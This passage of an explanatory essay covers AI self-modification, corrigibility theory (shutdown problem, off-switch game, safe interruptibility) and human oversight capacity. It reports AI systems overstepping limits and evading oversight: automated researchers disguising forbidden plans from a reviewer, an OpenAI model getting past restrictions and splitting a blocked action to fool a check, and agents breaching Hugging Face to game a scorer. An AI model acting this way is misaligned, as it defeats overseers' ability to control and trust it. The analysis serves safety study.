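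| Change | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

For memory, the agent was instructed to treat its notes as reference and decide for itself. This helped, but the agent was still far less safe than it had been without notes.

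The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at each task and combined them, much like the voting that improves answers to maths problems. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, and the most detailed one was sometimes the most harmful. If each attempt has a 54.4 per cent chance of being harmful and the workflow always picks a harmful one whenever there is one, the overall rate is 1 − 0.456³, or about 91 per cent. The measured rate of 83 per cent isn't far below this.

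An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was offering refunds far too readily. In 40 other cases, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Leading models of 2025 favoured what had previously earned good ratings over the interests of users or the business in more than 60 per cent of these cases, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers chose memories likely to provoke this behaviour, the figures show that the problem can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

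To test how agents make and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues gave them pairs of related tasks. In the first, an agent might write a small program to unpack a file, and in the second it might reuse that program on a file from an untrusted source. Averaged over eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely because the tool was insecure or the agent used it carelessly. When the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. It refused 69 per cent of the time when told to assess the project's safety first, which means that many of its earlier failures came from not checking.

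Absolute-Zero updates its own weights by having a single model alternately invent programming tasks and learn by solving them. Shao and colleagues trained two models this way for 200 steps and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level.

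These two patterns require different kinds of monitoring. When safety declines gradually, regular tests can reveal the trend in time to stop training. In the refund case, a test at round 50 would have given no warning of what happened before round 60. Whoever oversees such an agent would need to check it after unusual events as well as on a schedule.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an acceptance test is good enough that each accepted change has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault nobody notices. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one after n changes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

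| Accepted changes | Chance of at least one hidden fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

To keep the total risk at 1 per cent over 100 changes, the risk per change would have to be about 1 in 10,000. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive inherits only its ancestors' changes, so the number of changes to count is the length of its line of descent, not the number of variants the system has tried.

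Faults often aren't independent. If they all come from the same gap in the test, they will tend to occur together. The expected number over 100 changes is still 1, but the system is more likely to have none, and if it has any, it may have many.

The table also assumes that nobody ever finds an old fault. If a full check after each later change has a 20 per cent chance of finding each existing fault, a fault lasts for about five changes on average. The chance that the system has a fault at any given time then levels off at about 5 per cent. The check must be able to find faults that the acceptance test missed, so repeating that test would achieve much less.

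Even a test that works perfectly at every step can allow a large overall change if the standard it applies also changes. Suber called one version of this "desire surfing". A machine that wants A revises its code to get A, and as a side effect comes to want B. It then revises its code to get B and comes to want C. It approves each change according to its desires at the time, but it may end up with desires its first version would have hated. Suber saw no reason why the series should stop.

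Suber was asking how to treat future machines that count as persons, and he didn't think desire surfing was always bad. Many adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. He argued that outsiders shouldn't stop a machine that is competent to choose and puts only itself at risk. He took a different view when others could be harmed, as when a machine flies a passenger plane. The easy way to protect the passengers is to make the machine incapable of modifying itself. If the job requires learning, people should at least prevent changes that could disable it in flight.

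He also discussed keeping back-ups and making changes expire after a set time. Both can undo damage to the machine, but they can't undo any harm it did to people in the meantime. He therefore suggested that a machine might experiment only when it has no important work to do or can't hurt anyone.

### Models that repair other models

The same kind of loop can make a model safer if the acceptance test measures safety. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of users and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. The agents changed other models rather than themselves,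 but a laboratory could use the same process on their successor.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. If a model scored 0.4 on a safety benchmark before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method achieved (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the possible improvement. They combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method couldn't win by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring another. A separate program calculated the scores, and the agents never saw the test questions.

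For each of the ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent, which reduced models' flattery, political bias and susceptibility to one way of tricking them into harmful answers.

The agents also outperformed people, though under unequal conditions. Experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. However, the people couldn't test and refine their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

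They checked for side effects and rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions, but they used so few test questions that a 10-point drop could pass. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If a laboratory compared each new version only with the one before, three changes that each lowered a score by 10 points could all pass, for a total drop of 30. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline sooner.

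The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they retested the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

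They also had a weaker model train a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence about behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

AI companies now report that models lead a substantial part of such research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined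 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Less structured research is harder to automate and harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

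## Systems that pursue goals, and whether they accept correction

Researchers chose two unpublished questions and left Claude agents to work out the answers. Someone who gives a system a goal like this can often predict the outcome much better than the steps.

### What a goal lets an observer predict

*Belief in Intelligence* considers what a weak chess player expects when they call the champion Garry Kasparov better than a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can't predict Kasparov's next move, and would guess the same move for either grandmaster in the same position. Their expectation must therefore be about the result, that Kasparov will win, rather than about any particular move.

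Chess ratings can be used to predict a player's average score without predicting its moves. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. A program rated 400 points above its opponent should average 0.91, and one rated 800 points above should average 0.99. Anyone who could predict all of a program's moves could play as well as it does by making the same moves.

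The chess program will look for another route to checkmate if its opponent blocks one, as the goal-directed word processor looks for a way around a locked clause. But an observer who knows the program's goal can predict only the result it will aim for. The program may give up its queen to win, which will surprise anyone who assumed it would protect its strongest piece.

In chess, a system can pursue its goal only through legal moves. Engineers seldom have a comparable list of allowed actions for the physical world. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) mentions a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

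### Why most goals give a reason to avoid interruption

Staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, which is worth 1, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, the expected value is 0.9. If it disables the switch and the lost time reduces the value by 0.02, the expected value is 0.98. The robot needs only what Samuel called a subsidiary intention to prefer disabling the switch, not a fear of death or a will of its own.

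The same reasoning applies to corrections short of shutdown. Suppose a system maximises a utility function U, and its programmers realise they should have given it U* instead. Soares and colleagues point out that the system will usually score lower on U if it switches to pursuing U*. It may understand what the programmers meant and still have a reason to prevent the change, because U doesn't reward it for doing what they meant.

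In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) makes the argument precise. He considers a system that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. He proves that, under certain conditions, a system that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will reliably try to get them to press it. "Prefers" need only mean that the system acts as if it had the preference. Most of the conditions are standard in decision theory, for example that a system which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He also proves that the more patient a system is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. This result is more worrying for designers, because most useful long-term work requires patience.

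None of this applies to a system that can't affect whether people stop it. Samuel's checkers program was one, and Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals at once. If the coffee robot also has the goal of respecting people's wishes, resisting shutdown would help it get the coffee but conflict with that other goal, and the argument doesn't establish which matters more. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that something is going wrong, which may change what the system should expect if it carries on.

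Claims about "most goals" also depend on how one counts them. If being off is one of five possible outcomes and every ranking of the five is equally likely, being off comes first in only a fifth of the rankings. With 100 outcomes, the share is 1 per cent. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave a more sophisticated argument of this type, which assumes that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad replies that training doesn't work like that, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar complaint about earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. We can infer little about how a system will act on its actual values from how it would act under most rearrangements of them.

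These are good objections to the idea that resistance is nearly inevitable. But Thorstad mainly doubts a narrower claim, that systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to an existential catastrophe. The owner of a coffee robot has a more ordinary problem. A second goal could outweigh the robot's first, but only if somebody gives the robot that goal and makes it strong enough. Tests have found that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) creates further tests by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work.

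### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a system would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their system aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind whose value to the person is U, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U;
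- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the system off.

A person who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U, 0). In every possible case this is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either:

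E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value given what the system believes. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options.

Suppose the system gives a 90 per cent chance that U is +10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −20:

| Choice | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
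| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The system gains 2 by waiting, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good. The gain comes entirely from the one case in ten in which the person prevents a loss of 20.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

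This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Mistakes subtract 11e, of which 9e comes from stopping good actions and 2e from allowing bad ones. In this example, a nervous supervisor who keeps stopping harmless work gives the system more reason to bypass them than a careless one who occasionally lets something bad through.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the more forgiving assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time but allows the bad one only 2 per cent of the time, waiting is worth about 7.9. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the system's choice depends on just five statistics.

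A system that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure that U is +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so acting is better unless the judge never makes mistakes, in which case the two are equal. If it is sure that U is −20, it should switch itself off, because waiting only adds the risk that the judge allows the action by mistake.

A system's certainty matters most when it is unjustified. Suppose the true chances are still 90 and 10 per cent, but the system puts them at 99 and 1. It then estimates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will wait only for a judge who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. With a judge who errs 5 per cent of the time, it acts at once, even though acting is really worth 7 and waiting would have been worth 8.45. A system that keeps learning about its user could become less willing to wait as its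 confidence grows, even if nobody changes its goal.

Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, for example when a driverless car is taking a toddler to nursery and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

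The game assumes that waiting does no harm, but a real supervisor may take too long to respond. If the delay lowers utility by 1, the system in the example should wait only when the supervisor errs less than 9 per cent of the time. The game also assumes that the off switch is the system's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

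Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that a system can be uncertain about the wrong thing. Their example is a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. Its programmers assume they can always correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The system might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when they try to stop it drugging people. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch counts as evidence that the action is bad. A real system has to learn or be told to interpret the switch that way, and the programmers could make mistakes in setting this up too.

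### Interrupting a system that learns

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying one in. Half the time it is raining, and a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. Trips then earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

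Their remedy has two parts. The interruption has to override the robot's choice of action for a while, so that its records show it standing still in the rain and not a failed attempt to carry a box. The learning rule must also ignore the override. Two standard rules differ in this respect. Each estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: reward + value of the best next action
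- Sarsa: reward + value of the next action the robot actually takes

Ignoring discounting, once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1 because it uses the best next action, carrying the box, even if the override made the robot stand still. Sarsa averages the values of the two actions the robot actually took and gets 0.5. As a result, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa solves the problem by using the action the robot would have chosen after an interruption.

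"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a system as safely interruptible if its learned behaviour still approaches the best behaviour for a world without interruptions. To guarantee this, the override must sometimes fail, though less and less often, because a robot that people always stop in some situation never learns what would have happened there. In one schedule that works, the override fails with probability c/√n after n visits to a situation, where the designer chooses c. With c = 0.1, it fails 10 per cent of the time at first and 0.1 per cent of the time after 10,000 visits. That may be acceptable for a robot sorting boxes, but few people would accept it for a robot near a cliff.

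The main objection is that the result covers learning from past interruptions and doesn't settle what happens when a system can work out in advance what the button does. Orseau and Armstrong prove a version for an idealised agent that plans in any computable, deterministic world, but it relies on the same override, which the agent can't remove. They were also unsure whether every learning method could have the property. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which are now widely used to train language models, among those that lack it unless modified. The property is harder to achieve when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives conditions that are sufficient when the agents learn about their joint actions but not when each learns independently.

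A system that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it can also be inconvenient. If the warehouse closes at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish what it is doing and not pick up a heavy box at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong think planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Four conditions for corrigibility

Soares and colleagues wanted more than a system that stops. They call a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

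- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They then tried to write a utility function for a simple case, a system with a shutdown button. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the system. If shutdown is worth 4, the system has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 15, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. At exactly 10 it has neither reason. The value of the work changes as things go well or badly, so the value of shutdown has to change with it. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference method does this by giving the system, on shutdown, the utility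 it would otherwise have expected.

The version that Soares and colleagues examined makes the system shut down when somebody presses the button, and the system won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Suppose the system is writing software to run the machinery on a building site, and adding a response to the stop button would take an extra minute. The compensation makes the outcome equally good for the system with or without a working stop button, so it leaves the response out. This violates the fourth condition, which matters most for systems that rewrite themselves.

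The compensation can also give the system a reason to have its button pressed. Suppose the system will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value with the button unpressed would be 10, and the system would receive that amount as compensation on tails. Building the arm therefore raises its expected value from 5 to 10. A system that cannot reach its own button might do damage after bad luck so that people would press it.

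Soares and colleagues concluded that no known utility function met all their requirements, and that the requirements themselves were unclear. A system that puts no effort into preserving its shutdown button is unsafe, but one that puts unlimited effort into it may check the button forever and do no work. Even "shut down" is hard to define for a system that is constructing a building, since stopping the cranes at once could endanger people nearby. The requirements also don't specify who counts as a programmer, and a system that accepts correction from everybody will accept it from a thief.

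*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escapes people's control and reaches its own off button, it will press the button, so an escape should end in shutdown rather than harm. The obvious objection, as when shutdown was worth 15, is that the system might threaten or manipulate people into turning it off. The paper argues that this isn't so serious.

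### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's theorem about the button applies to systems that prefer one outcome to the other, so he proposes building systems that lack this preference. The lack of preference can't be ordinary indifference. If a delivery robot is indifferent between running for ten minutes with one delivery and running for an hour with either two or three, it should also be indifferent between making two and three deliveries in that hour. It would then have no reason to make the third.

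A preferential gap avoids this. The robot prefers neither the short run nor the long one, and slightly improving one of them doesn't create a preference. It has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it still prefers three deliveries to two when both runs last an hour. Since pressing the button changes how long the robot runs, it has no preference that would make it spend effort keeping the button unpressed.

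Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026, in work that Thorstad describes. They trained small systems to collect coins on a grid, where moving onto certain squares delayed shutdown. They reduced the reward when a system kept choosing runs of the same length. The systems learned to choose almost randomly between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible either way.

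Thorstad objects that this makes a system much less useful. Suppose a system can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long run. An ordinary learner always takes the long run and gets two, while the trained system averages 1.5. If the long run offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. The experiment's measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

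How much the loss matters depends partly on how likely systems are to resist shutdown without the training, and Thorstad doubts that they are likely to. The training also makes a system somewhat less predictable, though easier to control. An observer knows that the ordinary learner will take the long run, but can only guess which run the trained one will take. These results come from small grids, where a system has few ways to affect its own shutdown.

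*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps of this kind with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. In its model, the system's task is to satisfy human preferences, and what people want from its work shouldn't depend on whether they want it to shut down.

### Systems that answer but don't act

A chess program can analyse a position and leave the move to a person. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building advanced AI this way and called it "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The user can reject the route, and the program does nothing about it.

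Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that general capabilities could come from many separate services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part. People could get nearly everything they want from a superintelligent agent without building a system that pursues long-term goals of its own. Even developing new services could be split into such tasks.

Yoshua Bengio and others made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain data and answer questions with explicit probabilities. It could help with scientific research, act as a check on the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

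An answer can still affect the world. Suppose a system is rewarded for accurate forecasts about a bank. If it forecasts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank always fails, whereas a forecast of survival is right only 80 per cent of the time. The system therefore scores best by forecasting failure, which causes the bank to fail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests limiting such systems to counterfactual questions, for instance what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. It also suggests training them towards an objective that doesn't depend on how they interact with the world.

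The usual reply is that users will turn systems that only answer questions into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that they have a strong economic reason to do so, because having a person approve every step slows the work down. A program that takes 200 steps of two seconds each would finish in about seven minutes, and 30 seconds of human review per step would add 100 minutes. Branwen also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to make.

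The conversion takes very little work. A short program prompts the model for the command that would best advance the task, runs it, sends back the result and repeats. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine already work roughly like this. The argument about the coffee then applies to the program and model together. If disabling the off switch is the action most likely to get the coffee delivered, a model that answers accurately will give that answer when asked.

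The proposals still have some value. The program around the model can be short enough for a person to read, and it can include a stop that the model cannot change. It can also use a separate answerer to check whether each command is likely to do harm before running it. But anyone with access to the model can write a program without these protections.

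## Human review of systems that keep changing

A stop that the model can't change helps only if a person uses it in time. That person has to observe what the system is doing, judge whether it is a problem, and intervene. Wiener argued that machines can act faster than people can complete these steps. If the system also keeps changing, reviewers may be studying a version that is no longer running.

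### Delay and capacity

An agent that takes 10 actions a minute will take 300 before anyone hears of a problem that takes 30 minutes to detect. If the person on duty then needs 20 minutes to work out what the alert means and 10 more to stop the run, the total is 600. In general,

actions before the stop = actions per minute × (minutes to observe + minutes to judge + minutes to intervene)

Faster detection would reduce only part of this total. A monitor that raised the alert after one minute would cut it from 600 to 310, because people would still take the other 30 minutes.

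Reviewers can also run out of time. If a system makes 400 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, each day's changes take 100 hours, which is a full day's work for 20 people who can each do five hours of careful reading. A firm with only 10 reviewers gets through 200 changes a day, so after five days it has a backlog of 1,000, and a new change waits five days for review. In that time the system makes another 2,000 changes, some of them built on the one still waiting.

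Automated monitors read much faster than people, but somebody has to judge their alarms. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 daily sessions go wrong, and a monitor flags nine of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes about 109 alarms, of which nine are real. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes about 27 hours, and a person who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

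### Twice the output and less reading

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through a large increase in output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging makes it part of the product.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

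Output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI didn't necessarily cause all of this. When He and colleagues compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they put the gain from using the tools at about 1.46 times. Meanwhile review changed a good deal:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
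| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, so for every 100 at the start there were about 310 at the end. Humans reviewed roughly 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the 310. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many requests, and the typical request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

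Careful review also stayed slow. Among merged requests that received written comments from a human, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times improved mainly because more requests were merged without this kind of review.

None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

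These measures are weak evidence of how well anyone reviewed the code. A lenient reviewer raises the merge rate, and nobody reverses a change because of a fault they haven't noticed. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that the company may have used its AI label more often on safer changes. A reviewer who approves a request without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have approved it without reading it. A researcher could test how carefully reviewers read by planting known faults in a sample of requests and counting how many they catch. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

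### Approving changes in advance

The traditional way to keep review manageable is to freeze the system. Engineers test one version and get it approved, and users run exactly that version. Any significant change creates a new version, which goes through the same process. Reviewers always know what they are approving, and the number of reviews depends on how often the maker releases a new version. But users have to live with every known fault until the next version is approved.

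The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offers makers of AI-based devices a way to avoid some of the repetition. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new submission each time it wants to modify a device significantly. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a "predetermined change control plan" removes that need for the changes it covers. The FDA published its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

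- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods the maker will use to develop, validate and introduce them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Afterwards the maker can carry out the listed changes without returning for each one.

For example, the maker of an imaginary program that looks for wrist fractures on X-rays plans to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals. The maker will test each version on 1,000 images kept out of training, 200 of which show a fracture. A new version may replace the old one only if it finds at least 184 of the fractures and wrongly flags no more than 80 of the other images. In the impact assessment, the maker notes that a version might improve on new scanners and get worse on old ones, so the maker will report results for each type. A version that passes all the checks can go into use,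 but one that looks for bone tumours isn't in the plan and needs its own submission.

NASA did something similar when it checked its rocket across the whole range of an adaptive multiplier before launch. In both cases somebody could state the permitted range in advance. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a coding agent that edits its own program, because nobody can list the edits beforehand.

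The test in a plan can also be weaker than it looks. A version whose true detection rate is only 90 per cent still has about a one-in-five chance of finding 184 or more fractures out of 200. If the maker tries three such versions and their results are independent, at least one will pass about half the time. The risk from accepted changes can build up in this way, so a plan should limit how often the maker can try again on the same images.

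The FDA's guidance consists of recommendations, so it isn't evidence that devices with such plans do better or worse for patients. Testing that would require comparing errors before and after each update, ideally alongside errors from similar devices that were not updated.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for "high-risk" systems, such as some that employers use to choose staff. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, disregard or override their output, and stop them. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The duties for high-risk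 systems don't apply yet. They were postponed in July, and the new starting dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A system could have the required stop button and still give its supervisor too little time to press it. A useful test of oversight would measure how long real supervisors take to notice a staged fault and stop the system.

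### A model that worked for too long alone

In 2026, several AI agents did things their developers hadn't authorised. One was a model that OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods and was testing in limited internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff told it to post some results only in an internal chat channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to post theirs on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point.

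Approving actions one at a time didn't solve the problem. In another case, an automatic check blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model then split the attempt into parts the check didn't recognise. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to consider the purpose of a whole sequence of actions.

It paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

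1. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model had done.
5. It replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards.

The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. The replay also covered a small set of failures that the designers already knew about, so it is better evidence that the safeguards would catch those failures again than that they would catch new ones. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after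 it restored limited access.

### Seven weeks of missed signals

On 20 July, the day it published that account, OpenAI also connected a different set of its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into software and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

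Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could pass anyway. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to satisfy.

OpenAI had several chances to notice. This sequence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes from the company's technical report:

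| Date in 2026 | What happened | What delayed a full response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and some unauthorised internet access | The leaders of the July response don't learn of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff on call decide that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an outage | The team repairs the damage, and the tests resume |
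| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | The monitors that read agents' reasoning aren't running on these tests |
| 19 July | Another alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI begins to stop the runs |

Fortune (2026) stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week afterwards and that its monitoring was inadequate. That was certainly true in July, but people had seen part of the problem in May, and in June the alert reached somebody who could have acted on it. More monitoring wouldn't have helped much on 27 June unless it had also changed the staff's judgement.

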